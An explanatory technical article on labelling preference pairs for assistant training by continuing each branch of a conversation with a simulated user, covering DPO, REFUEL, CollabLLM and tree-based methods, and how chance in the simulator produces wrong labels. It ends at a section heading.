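# Using simulated users to continue branched conversations for preference training

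## Branched conversations, preference pairs and simulated users

Developers of AI assistants train their models partly on pairs of replies to the same message, with the better reply marked. Usually a person or another language model reads the two replies and picks the better one. In a newer practice, the developer copies the conversation, puts one reply into each copy, continues each copy with a second language model writing the user's messages, and prefers the reply whose copy ends better. The aim is to reward replies whose benefits appear later in the conversation, such as a well-placed question. The drawback is that the preference now depends on a simulated user, whose messages change from one run to the next.

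### Preference pairs and DPO

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply to a conversation, and training shifts those probabilities. Researchers call a model in this role a policy. Preference training feeds the policy preference pairs, each made of a conversation so far, a chosen reply and a rejected reply. The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate reward model that turns comparisons into numerical scores, then trains the policy by trial and error to earn high ones. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shorter route. Their method, DPO, adjusts the policy on the pairs directly, by minimizing this quantity:

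$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$x$ is the conversation so far, $y_w$ is the chosen reply (w for "winner") and $y_l$ is the rejected one (l for "loser"). The dataset of pairs is $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over it. The policy being trained has adjustable parameters $\theta$ and gives reply $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference policy. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

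The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more likely reply $y$ has become since training began, and the loss falls when the chosen reply has gained more than the rejected one. At the first step the policy equals its reference, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The logistic function comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one option beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes the method's appeal to its simplicity, since it needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop.

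That simplicity is a drawback when labels are noisy. The formula uses only which reply won, not the margin, so it treats a win by 8 points to 3 the same as a win by 8 points to 7.9. Rafailov and colleagues also show that DPO weights each pair by how badly the policy currently misorders it. If a pair has the wrong reply marked as chosen, it therefore gains weight as the policy improves on correctly labelled pairs of the same kind.

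### What a score for the reply alone leaves out

Annotators usually read a conversation and rank several options for the assistant's next message. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, argue that this makes a clarifying question hard to value, because its benefit depends on an answer the user hasn't given yet, while a full reply that guesses what the user meant looks complete. They suspect this labelling practice explains why assistants so often guess, though they did not test this on commercial training data. One of their examples is a question about football, which two leading models of the time answered as if "football" had only one meaning.

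Ambiguity of this kind is common. Zhang and colleagues use a set of real search queries, about 56% of which earlier annotators had judged ambiguous. To compare candidate replies to a query, they continue the conversation with several simulated users, each expecting a different answer. If the candidate is a clarifying question, each simulated user replies to it, the model then answers, and a program checks that answer against the one the user expected. The candidate that satisfies the most users is labelled as preferred, and ties go to the direct answer so that the model does not learn to ask needlessly. Across three base models, training on these labels raised the match between predicted and expected answers by 4 to 5 percentage points over training on standard labels, though the test also used a simulated user.

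Longer tasks show the same reversal. In a coding example from *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a judge model that read only the immediate replies preferred code full of unrequested steps, but the reply that asked a question first scored higher after further simulated turns.

Users often show what they think of a reply in their next message, which a score of the reply alone can't take into account. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which users pushed back on assistants' output 44% of the time, by correcting or interrupting. The paper's own labelling of WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, gives a much lower figure. About 14% of follow-up messages criticize the assistant, roughly 1% praise it and the rest do neither. So the rate depends heavily on the data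 and on what counts as pushback. The low figure also means that a reply's effects mostly show up in how the work goes, and seldom as an explicit complaint.

### A cover letter in two branches

Suppose a user writes, "Can you help me with a cover letter?" That message is the prefix, the part of the conversation that both branches share. The developer samples two candidate turns from the assistant. In turn A, the assistant asks which job the letter is for. In turn B, it immediately writes a generic letter that praises the applicant's communication skills and leaves the employer's name blank.

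Each candidate turn starts a branch, which consists of the prefix, that turn and everything after it. The developer then runs a continuation, in which the assistant and a user simulator (a language model that writes the user's messages) exchange messages for a set number of rounds. In this example, the simulator's instructions include a goal that the assistant never sees. The user wants to become an archive assistant at the city museum and has spent six years working in a bookshop.

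In one continuation of turn A, the simulated user names the museum job and mentions the bookshop. The assistant writes a letter about cataloguing stock and handling old volumes. The user asks for a shorter letter, and the assistant trims it. In one continuation of turn B, the user complains that the letter could be for any job. The assistant asks which job it is, and the user names the museum but doesn't mention the bookshop. The second letter names the right employer but includes no relevant experience.

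Both continuations ran for two more user messages. A judge model with the hidden goal in its prompt now scores each conversation from 0 to 10, and gives A's continuation 9 and B's continuation 6. The preference pair consists of the prefix, turn A as chosen and turn B as rejected. The label depended on the simulated messages, but the pair leaves them out, and DPO trains only on turns A and B. The pair also doesn't record whether the museum letter was a typical outcome or a lucky one.

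### What the simulator receives

A user simulator needs the conversation so far and, nearly always, a goal. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) includes a widely used prompt, adapted from Wu and colleagues. It tells an ordinary assistant model to act as a human user and supplies the chat history and a summary of the user's goal. It also tells the model to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes, mention personal preferences and keep to the goal. Before each message, the model notes what the assistant has offered so far and what is still missing. When it judges that the goal has been met or is out of reach, it outputs a signal that ends the conversation.

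A persona can replace the simulated user's standard rules of conduct. In one set-up, Suh and colleagues randomly draw a persona for each conversation from a small pool. The pool includes a user who strays from the topic with side questions, one who types carelessly, and an impatient one who answers a clarifying question with "just guess".

A simulated user can work without a stated goal or persona. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) just show the model the dialogue and ask what question it would ask next if it were the user.

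All of these are role-playing simulators, general assistant models prompted to act as the user. A fine-tuned simulator gets its behaviour from training on messages that real users wrote. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained one on some 344,000 WildChat conversations to predict the user's side. It works from the conversation so far and a short statement of the user's aim, and it too can end the exchange. The statement gives a broad objective without particulars, because a simulator given no aim could not be steered towards a chosen task, and one given every detail repeated the statement back. A broad objective also suits the way people behave, since they rarely state everything they want in the first message.

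### The user as a random transition

The same simulator with the same prompt rarely writes the same message twice. A language model produces text by drawing one piece at a time from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls the spread of that distribution. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely piece, and at higher values it picks other pieces more often. Suh and colleagues run their simulators at a temperature of 0.7 and their assistant at 1.0. They also restrict the simulators to the smallest set of pieces that together hold 90% of the probability. A small difference early on, such as whether the user mentions the bookshop, changes every later message.

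Reinforcement learning has a standard description for such situations, the Markov decision process, and Gao and colleagues apply it to conversation. The state is the transcript up to the user's latest message. The action is the assistant's reply. Then comes the transition to the next state, which consists of adding the user's next message, and since the user could have answered in many ways the transition is random. A reward arrives at the end, for the conversation as a whole. In their 2026 paper, Naous and colleagues write the probability of a conversation with $N$ exchanges as

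$$P = \prod_{t=0}^{N-1} P_U(u_{t+1}\mid c_t)\; P_A(a_{t+1}\mid c_t, u_{t+1}),$$

where $c_t$ is the transcript after $t$ exchanges, $u_{t+1}$ the user's next message and $a_{t+1}$ the assistant's reply to it. $P_U$ belongs to the user, real or simulated, and $P_A$ to the assistant. The developer trains $P_A$. Whoever or whatever plays the user supplies $P_U$, and with it the world in which the assistant learns. For the cover letter, both branches share the factor for the opening request. They part at the first reply, and from there each accumulates its own run of chance.

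A benchmark for customer-service agents gives an idea of how much chance can affect the outcome of a simulated conversation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to play a customer with a hidden instruction. In one case, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, prefers whatever saves the most money, and is sad, in debt and brief. Repeated trials of a task start from the same instruction and database, so only the sampling of the two models' messages can differ. In the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single trials, but the probability that it would succeed in all eight of eight trials was only about 25%. Without chance, each task would have had the same result every time, and the two figures would have been equal. The experiment does not measure how much of the variation came from the simulated user and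 how much from the agent.

Personas add to the variation in outcomes. If the impatient user is drawn for the cover letter example, that user answers turn A's question with "just guess". The assistant then writes the same generic letter that turn B delivered one message earlier. Branch B may well score higher as a result, which would flip the preference label even though neither candidate turn has changed.

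### Why people cannot do this job

Using real users would remove the doubt about whether the simulator behaves like a person, but the first obstacle is the number of conversations needed. One training run by Suh and colleagues takes about 300 steps with 320 simulated conversations each, or close to 100,000 conversations. Wu and colleagues, who tested their finished assistant on people, paid 10 dollars per conversation, and a conversation lasted 28 minutes on average. At those rates, a single run would cost about a million dollars and take 47,000 hours, more than twenty years of full-time work for one person. The simulated conversations were shorter than the human ones, so the actual totals would be lower, but Suh and colleagues made sixteen such runs for one paper. People would also have to be available throughout training to talk to versions of the model that nobody had yet checked.

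A large company could perhaps pay for that, but it still could not return a person to an earlier point in the conversation. Gao and colleagues point out that returning to an earlier state is a strong assumption in most of reinforcement learning but trivial for a language model, because the developer can feed it the partial transcript again. Someone who has just read the museum letter, however, cannot go back to the opening request and respond to turn B as if for the first time. Records of real conversations do not help, because each contains only one reply at each point and one sequel. Even in Suh and colleagues' user study, where participants saw two replies side by side at every turn, the conversation continued only from the preferred reply, so no one found out where the other would have led. Assigning different people to the two branches avoids the memory problem, but then the branches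 differ in their users as well as in their opening replies.

Simulation therefore makes the comparison possible, but it leaves three questions about the resulting label. The first is whether turn A won because asking was the better move or because the simulated user happened to be forthcoming in this run. The second is how many continuations of each branch a developer must average to tell which. The third is whether an assistant trained on many thousands of such pairs has learned to help people with cover letters or has learned the simulator's habits. Running more continuations reduces the error due to luck, but not the error due to differences between the simulator and real users, because every continuation comes from the same simulator.

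## What a branch is worth, and how training pipelines estimate it

The judge's 9 for turn A is based on one continuation. If the simulated user had answered "just guess", the same turn might have earned a 5. To tell whether asking was better, a developer needs the average score over all possible continuations. There are too many to list, so training pipelines estimate the average from a few, often only one.

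### Branch value

Let $x$ be the prefix, $a$ a candidate turn and $g$ the user's goal. After the candidate turn, the user and the assistant exchange $d$ further pairs of messages, and a scoring function $R$ turns the whole conversation into a number. The branch value is the expected score:

$$V_d(a\mid x,g)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,a,u_1,a_1,\dots,u_d,a_d\mid g)\big],\qquad u_t\sim P_U,\quad a_t\sim P_A$$

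Here $u_t$ is the user's $t$-th message after the candidate turn, $a_t$ is the assistant's reply to it, and $d$ is the continuation depth. As before, $P_U$ belongs to the user and $P_A$ to the assistant. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of quantity a Q-value, the expected reward from taking a particular action and then following a fixed policy.

A candidate turn's value therefore depends on the user. Suppose the user answers turn A's question 70% of the time, after which the branch scores 9, and otherwise says "just guess", after which it scores 5. Turn A is then worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.8. If turn B, the generic letter, leads to a score of 6 in 80% of continuations and 8 in the rest, it is worth 6.4, so asking is better by 1.4 points. With an impatient user who answers only 20% of the time, turn A's value drops to 5.8, and the generic letter becomes the better choice.

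In one experiment, Gao and colleagues take all the user's messages from recorded conversations, so the next message stays the same whatever the assistant writes. That message answers a clarifying question only by coincidence, so the assistant gains little by asking one.

The value also depends on which model writes the assistant's later replies, because how much a question helps depends on how well the later reply uses the answer. If a weaker model would use the museum job and the bookshop to write a letter worth only 6, turn A is worth 5.7.

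The comparison also depends on the depth at which the branches are judged. At depth 0, the judge compares a question with a complete letter, and the letter probably wins. At depth 1, branch A contains a letter for the museum, while branch B contains a generic letter, a complaint and a late question. At depth 2, branch B has a second letter and has partly caught up. After ten exchanges, both users would probably have a good letter, and the main difference would be how much work it took them. A score that ignores the user's effort would rate the branches about equally.

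### Averaging several continuations

CollabLLM, the method of Wu and colleagues, estimates branch value in the most direct way. For each candidate turn, the developer runs three continuations of two exchanges each and averages their scores. The authors call the quantity that this average estimates the multiturn-aware reward. The score of a single conversation $t$ has three parts:

$$R(t\mid g)=S(t,g)-\min\big(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens}(t),\,1\big)+J(t)$$

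$S$ measures success at the task. For documents, it is the BLEU score, which measures how much the wording overlaps with an article the user supposedly had in mind. For code, it is the pass rate on tests, and for mathematics, whether the final answer is correct. The middle term penalizes length, counted in tokens, the units of text that language models process. In code and mathematics, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 at 2,000 tokens, where it cancels the full score for a correct answer. For documents, whose length varies more, $\lambda$ is 0.0001. $J$ is a judge model's rating of how engaging the assistant was, from 0 to 1. Under the paper's interactivity prompt, the top rating is only for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". This rewards asking questions whether or not the answers improved anything.

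To build training data, Wu and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini as the user and GPT-4o as the assistant. After each user message, they sample several replies, estimate the value of each, and rank them. They pair a higher-ranked reply, labeled chosen, with a lower-ranked one, labeled rejected. They then add the chosen reply to the conversation, along with the user message that followed it in the simulation, and repeat the process at the next turn. For each of the three tasks, 500 conversations yielded 2,300 to 2,600 such turns.

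These pairs trained Llama-3.1-8B, which is much weaker than GPT-4o, but their labels reflect what a question is worth when GPT-4o handles the answer. In a second stage of training, the model being trained writes the assistant's side of the continuations, which removes this mismatch.

After both stages, the model did better in simulated tests on all three tasks than the original Llama, with or without a prompt telling it to ask questions. Its documents reached a BLEU score of 36.8, compared with 35.0 for the prompted Llama and 32.2 for the unprompted one. In the same order, the pass rates for code were 13.0%, 11.0% and 9.3%, and accuracy in mathematics was 16.5%, 12.5% and 11.0%.

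Wu and colleagues summarize the task results as an 18.5% improvement over the prompted model. That figure averages relative gains, and the largest contribution comes from mathematics, where on their 200 problems the gain amounts to 33 correct answers instead of 25. Two counts of this size would typically differ by about seven through chance alone, so the mathematics result says little by itself, although all three tasks point the same way. Interactivity changed much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 for documents, but interactivity was also part of the training score. The simulated user was GPT-4o-mini in the tests as well as in training. (A separate study with people comes later.)

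Wu and colleagues also took the model trained on coding conversations and tested it on questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original Llama. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. So it had learned both to recognize when a question was needed and to ask more often in general.

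### One continuation per branch and a squared loss

Three continuations of two exchanges mean twelve simulated messages for every candidate turn. Gao and colleagues run only one continuation per candidate and leave the averaging to the training loss. Their method, REFUEL, rests on a short argument. Write $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the scores of one continuation of each branch. By the definition of branch value, the average of $R_A$ over all continuations is $V(A)$, and the average of $R_B$ is $V(B)$. The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, so

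$$\mathbb{E}[R_A-R_B]=V(A)-V(B).$$

Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased because its average is the true value, even though single results may be far off. In the cover letter example with the patient user, one continuation of each branch gives a difference of 3 in 56% of cases, 1 in 14%, −1 in 24% and −3 in 6%. No single pair of continuations shows the true difference of 1.4, and 30% of pairs favour the wrong branch, but the average is exactly 1.4. Gao and colleagues sample the two continuations independently, but the estimate would be unbiased even without independence, as long as each score has the right average.

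The estimate is unbiased only with respect to the simulated user. If the simulator answers questions more readily than people do, the value difference between asking and guessing is too large in the simulation, and the unbiased estimate reproduces that error.

DPO, which keeps only the winner of each pair, can't make full use of an unbiased difference. REFUEL keeps the difference itself. Its derivation starts from a standard problem: find the policy with the highest expected branch value, minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy $\pi_t$. The solution multiplies the current probability of each reply $y$ by $\exp(\eta V(y))$, where $\eta$ controls the size of the step, and then divides by a constant so that the probabilities add up to 1. That constant is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prefix. Taking logarithms and subtracting the expressions for two replies to the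 same prefix therefore removes it:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\big[\log\rho(y)-\log\rho(y')\big]=V(y)-V(y'),\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

The left side contains the same log-ratios as DPO, and the right side contains branch values. These values are unknown, so Gao and colleagues replace each one with the score of a single continuation and train the policy to minimize the squared gap between the two sides. The best prediction under a squared loss is the mean of the targets. If the policy sees enough comparable pairs, with score differences of 3, 1, −1 and −3 in the proportions above, training pulls the left side towards 1.4.

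The condition about comparable pairs matters in practice because a given prefix usually appears only once, so the model has to average over similar conversations. Gao and colleagues prove a guarantee that accounts for this. If the policy predicts value differences well on average, enough rounds of training will produce at least one policy that performs nearly as well as any policy whose conversations the training data cover. The guarantee weakens as the prediction error grows.

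In their main experiment, Llama-3.1-70B played the user, Llama-3-8B was the assistant in training, and a separate reward model scored whole conversations. They drew a conversation length between one and five exchanges and ran one conversation to its end. Then they went back to a randomly chosen assistant turn, sampled a different reply, and continued from there to a second ending. Because the chosen turn is often the last one, about 46% of pairs have no simulated message after the candidate turn. On average, one exchange follows it.

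GPT-4 then compared the trained models' conversations with those of the original Llama on 500 test prompts. After one round of training, REFUEL won 54.6% of comparisons at the first turn and 59.4% at the fifth. A DPO model that also learned from simulated continuations, but of prefixes from a stored dataset, fell from 57.4% to 49.2%. With 500 prompts, chance typically moves a win rate by about 2 points, so it is unlikely to explain the 10-point gap between the two models at the fifth turn. REFUEL's squared loss accounts for little of that gap. A model trained with the same type of loss on stored prefixes averaged 54.2% over the five turns, against 52.7% for DPO on stored prefixes. More of the improvement seems to come from training on prefixes that the current model wrote.

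CollabLLM (Wu et al.) describes REFUEL (Gao et al.) as correlational, meaning it learns from the scores of finished conversations without simulating what other replies would have led to. But REFUEL does simulate the alternative, by returning to the same prefix. Both methods estimate the same quantity, but CollabLLM averages before it labels a pair, while REFUEL averages during training.

### One continuation per branch and a filter

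*Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) also runs one continuation per candidate, but keeps DPO and its winner-takes-all labels. It trains a counsellor for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. GPT-3.5 plays the patients, using 96 profiles that vary in age, gender, problem (smoking or obesity), earlier attempts to change and willingness to cooperate. It also serves as the judge, with a different prompt.

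At each turn, the counsellor model, Llama-2-7B, produces N replies (the paper doesn't report the number). A simulation extends each reply by five messages, three from the patient and two from the counsellor, and the judge then fills in two questionnaires about the extended conversation. One has five questions on satisfaction with the session. The other has 17 on the working alliance, which is the patient's sense of being understood and of working together with the counsellor. Each reply's score is the average of the two questionnaire averages. The highest-scoring reply becomes the chosen one, the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one, and the conversation continues from the chosen reply.

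Baruch and colleagues discard pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.1 to guard against unclear cases. This filter is weak because raising the judge's answer to a single satisfaction question by one point raises that questionnaire's average by 0.2 and the final score by 0.1, which is enough to keep the pair. The filter also can't separate a large difference in branch value from a large difference in luck, because each branch has only one continuation.

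They ran seven rounds of simulation and training with this look-ahead and seven without any. After each round, the new model talked to all 96 patients. The table gives the average final score, with the standard deviation across conversations in brackets. The untrained model scored 3.45 (0.74).

| Round | No look-ahead | Five messages ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.66 (0.82) | 3.71 (0.71) |
| 2 | 3.59 (0.88) | 3.79 (0.59) |
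| 3 | 3.68 (0.65) | 3.87 (0.61) |
| 4 | 3.78 (0.77) | 3.79 (0.52) |
| 5 | 3.61 (0.86) | 3.94 (0.56) |
| 6 | 3.64 (0.83) | 3.88 (0.63) |
| 7 | 3.57 (0.83) | 3.98 (0.41) |

Baruch and colleagues tested the best round of each kind against the untrained model and against each other. Both clearly beat the untrained model, but the 0.21-point gap between them is not statistically significant. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would turn up about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The figure is 21% for satisfaction alone and 3% for the working alliance, the only measure on which the gap is significant.

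The full table looks better for look-ahead than that test does. The look-ahead model was ahead in every round, and in the seventh the gap of 0.42 was more than four times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two such averages. But each model started from the one before it, so the rounds are not separate trials. There was only one training run with look-ahead and one without, and a second pair might have come out differently. The scores also come from the same judge and simulated patients that produced the training labels, and Baruch and colleagues report only a moderate correlation between the judge and human ratings.

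### Branching again further down

A developer can also branch the conversation again after the candidate turn, so that one opening leads to many endings. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a coach and a client, again for motivational interviewing. From one point in a conversation, the coach writes three candidate turns. The client writes three replies to each candidate, the coach writes three replies to each of those, and the client then writes three replies to each of the coach's, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 endings.

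The judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, scores every coach message from 1 to 5 on encouraging talk of change, on handling resistance and on empathy. The pipeline then works backwards from the ends of the tree. The value $Q$ of a message $n$ is its own score plus a discounted average of the values of the messages directly below it:

$$Q(n)=r(n)+\gamma\cdot\frac{1}{|C(n)|}\sum_{n'\in C(n)}Q(n')$$

$C(n)$ is the set of replies to $n$, and $\gamma \le 1$ gives later messages less weight. Client messages have a score of zero, so the last layer of client replies adds nothing. By this formula, each of the first three coach turns is worth its own score plus $\gamma^2$ times the average score of the nine coach messages that follow it. Those nine come from only three client replies, so they contain less information about how client reactions vary than nine separate continuations would.

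The pipeline calculates this value separately for each of the three criteria. A coach turn becomes the chosen one in a pair only if it is at least as good as the other on all three and better on at least one.

Long and colleagues also train the client, preferring replies after which the coach does worse. The client therefore becomes harder to coach each round, which changes the value of any given coach turn. To measure the effect of training the client, they trained a second coach with a client that stayed fixed in its initial state. When tested with the client from the eighth round, the second coach averaged 3.10 and the main coach averaged 4.25.

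Only the main coach had practised with the difficult client's kind, though, so the test favoured it. On three other kinds of client, played by GPT-5.4-mini, the main coach competed with GPT-5.5, which had the judge's full scoring rules in its prompt. The main coach scored 0.07 and 0.09 points higher on two of them, about as much as chance would produce, and lower on the third. That is still a good result for a 32-billion-parameter model, but the large advantage appeared only with a client from its training.

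*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses a smaller tree in which the other party is an opponent. Over two rounds of speeches, two copies of a model defend different answers to a question about a short story before a judge model that cannot read the story. One debater writes two versions of its speech in each round, while the opponent's opening speech is the same in both branches. The two rounds produce four transcripts, and the judge assigns a confidence to the branching debater's answer at the end of each.

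A speech's score is the average confidence over the transcripts that contain it. An opening speech appears in two transcripts and a closing speech in one, so scores for opening speeches, which have more of the debate ahead of them, rest on more evidence. Each debate yields three preference pairs: one for the opening speech and, in each of the two branches, one for the closing speech.

Arnesen and colleagues also change the loss, so that narrow wins count for less than clear ones. Instead of marking one speech as the winner, they set a target probability that speech 0 is better than speech 1:

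$$P(y_0\succ y_1)=\sigma\big(\gamma\,(C_0-C_1)\big)$$

$C_0$ and $C_1$ are the average confidences, $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the DPO formula, and $\gamma$ (here a scaling factor) is 7 for debates. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 give a target of 99.6%, and confidences of 0.51 and 0.50 give about 52%, which is close to no preference.

The choice of loss made a clear difference here. After one round of training, two versions of the method that converted confidence into a score differently won 71% and 67% of their debates against a model trained with ordinary DPO. The version in the formula beat both. Soft targets limit the damage from near-ties, but they don't correct for luck. If one lucky ending raises a closing speech's score from 0.5 to 0.9, the model is trained as if the speech were clearly better.

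### How far ahead to simulate

Deeper branches give a reply's consequences more time to appear, but they require more messages and add more chance events unrelated to the candidate turn. They also give any difference between the simulator and real users more opportunities to affect the outcome.

Wu and colleagues compared depths of zero to three exchanges on the document task. Simulating at least one exchange gave better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than scoring the immediate reply, and results generally improved further with depth. They chose two exchanges to balance these gains against the extra computation. In the earlier coding example, both replies had a task score of zero at depth 0, because one contained wrong code and the other, a question, contained none.

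Gao and colleagues similarly compared REFUEL with a model that used the same type of squared loss and prefixes from its own simulated conversations, but learned only from the last reply, with nothing simulated afterwards. That model won 54.2% of comparisons on average, against 56.3% for REFUEL after one round. Simulating later turns therefore helped by about 2 percentage points, much less than the fifth-turn gap between REFUEL and the DPO model.

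Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Be Sure*, offer the cleanest test, because they label the same pairs of replies at two depths. Their assistant recommends films to a user played by Claude Sonnet 4. At each turn, they sample two replies and continue the conversation once from each until it ends, with a maximum of five turns per conversation. They score each reply by how much the assistant's uncertainty drops, which they measure by asking the assistant for five lists of five films and calculating how much the lists vary. One set of labels uses the drop right after the user's next message, and the other the drop by the end of the conversation.

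Neither depth was consistently better. With one collection of film conversations, the model trained on the short-range labels found the user's film in 27.9% of simulated conversations, and the model trained on the long-range labels in 27.0%, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. With a second collection, the model trained on the long-range labels did better, at 32.8% against 31.6%. Depth may have mattered so little because the measure Bai and colleagues use to score a reply changes as soon as the user reveals a preference, while a measure of the finished letter or program can't change until the assistant has used the information.

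The best depth therefore depends on how soon a reply's effect shows up in the score. For a clarifying question, one exchange is often enough, since the user's next message contains the answer and the assistant's next reply can use it. Zhang and colleagues stop there. A second exchange makes the comparison fairer by giving the assistant a chance to recover in the branch where it guessed instead of asking. There is little evidence about greater depths. None of these experiments holds the total number of simulated messages constant, so they can't show whether a developer with a fixed budget should run longer continuations or more of them.

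The table compares the pipelines. An exchange is one message from the user and one reply, and "depth" counts what follows the candidate turn.

| Pipeline | Simulated user | Candidates | Continuations per candidate | Depth | Judge or score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM (Wu and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | Several, ranked | 3 | 2 exchanges | Task success, length charge, judge model | DPO; PPO (reinforcement learning) in one variant |
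| REFUEL (Gao and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 1 | 0 to 4 exchanges, 1 on average | Reward model | Squared error on the score difference |
| Preference Tree Optimization (Baruch and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 | N, number not reported | 1 | 0 or 5 single messages | GPT-3.5 questionnaires | DPO, after a 0.1 filter |
| Coach and client (Long and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-32B, also in training | 3 | 3 client replies, then 9 coach messages | 1 further coach message with a score | GPT-5.4-mini | DPO for both sides |
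| Debate (Arnesen and colleagues) | Opposing debater, Llama-3-8B | 2 | 2 for opening speeches, 1 for closing | To the end of the debate | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | DPO with soft targets |
| Film recommendation (Bai and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 1 | To the end, at most 5 turns in all | Drop in uncertainty | DPO |

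## How chance in the simulated user decides which branch looks better

Four of the six pipelines in the table label at least some pairs from a single continuation per candidate, so the worse reply can be labeled better by chance. How often this happens depends on how widely each branch's scores vary around its value and how far apart the two branch values are.

### Where the spread comes from

Scores for the same candidate turn vary for three reasons. The simulated user writes different messages, the assistant writes different later replies, and the judge can give one transcript different scores. The variance of a score, its average squared distance from the mean, splits accordingly:

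$$s^2 = s_U^2 + s_A^2 + s_J^2$$

$s_U^2$ is the variance due to the simulator's random draws, after averaging over everything else. $s_A^2$ is the variance that the assistant's later draws add once the simulator's draws are fixed, and $s_J^2$ is the variance of the judge's scores for a fixed transcript. Because the two models take turns, a user message may matter only after a particular assistant reply. $s_A^2$ includes these joint effects.

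In the cover letter example, turn A scores 9 if the user answers the question (70% of the time) and 5 otherwise, so the user contributes a variance of 3.36. If the quality of the assistant's letters has a standard deviation of 0.7 points and the judge's scoring has a standard deviation of 0.5, these add 0.49 and 0.25, for a total variance of 4.1. The user accounts for 82% of that total, and a perfectly consistent judge would remove only 6%.

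Benchmark measurements show that none of the three sources is negligible. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) tests agents that look up patient records for a simulated user. For most tasks, the longest and shortest conversations with the same instruction differed by one to three user messages.

The assistant can also add a lot of randomness, even at temperature 0. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a web programming benchmark, the simulated user speaks only after the assistant's first attempt has failed, so first attempts should pass or fail on the same tasks with or without the simulated user. But the results differed on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) for one coding model and on 12.7% for a second.

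*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that use tools and images, compares complete reruns with reruns of the judge alone. Over three complete reruns, the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for one model and 0.70 for another. When only the judge was rerun, on stored transcripts, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79. The second model's figure is higher for the judge alone than for complete reruns, mostly because three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. Still, judge noise was clearly a substantial part of the total. None of these experiments separates the simulated user's share of the noise from the assistant's.

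Success rates over many tasks are also steadier than results on single tasks. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that imitate users with a given persona, ran the same tasks three times with two GPT-6 models. For each of four kinds of task, the pass rate over 500 to 700 tasks had a standard deviation of at most 2 points. But *AgentPersonaBench* cautions that findings about individual tasks reflect chance variation between dialogues, not fixed properties of a task. A preference label is like a result on a single task, because it depends on a few conversations and isn't averaged with other labels before training.

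### From spread to wrong labels

Suppose the scores of both branches follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation $s$, and the better branch is worth $\Delta$ more. The average of $n$ independent continuations has variance $s^2/n$. The difference between two such averages has variance $2s^2/n$, since independent variances add, and its mean is $\Delta$. The label is wrong whenever this difference falls below zero, which happens with probability

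$$P(\text{label error})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta}{s\sqrt{2/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

Suppose two branches have true values of 0.60 and 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the scores of continuations from the same branch have a standard deviation of 0.30. With one continuation per branch, chance typically shifts the difference between the two scores by about 0.42, roughly four times the true gap of 0.10. The middle column of the table shows how often the label is wrong in this case, and the columns on either side show the same for a smaller and a larger gap.

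| Continuations per branch | Gap 0.03 | Gap 0.10 | Gap 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 41% | 24% |
| 3 | 45% | 34% | 11% |
| 10 | 41% | 23% | 1% |
| 30 | 35% | 10% | under 0.01% |

When the gap is 0.10, a single continuation is little better than a coin flip. When two replies are almost equally good, even thirty continuations leave a third of the labels wrong, but those errors also do the least harm.

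Real scores are rarely normally distributed. In the cover letter example, each branch has only two possible scores. With one continuation per branch, the formula (adapted for unequal spreads) predicts 24% wrong labels, and the true figure is 30%. With three, it predicts 11%, and the true figure is 12%. Averages of more scores are closer to normally distributed, so the formula becomes more accurate as $n$ grows.

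### Noise or confounding?

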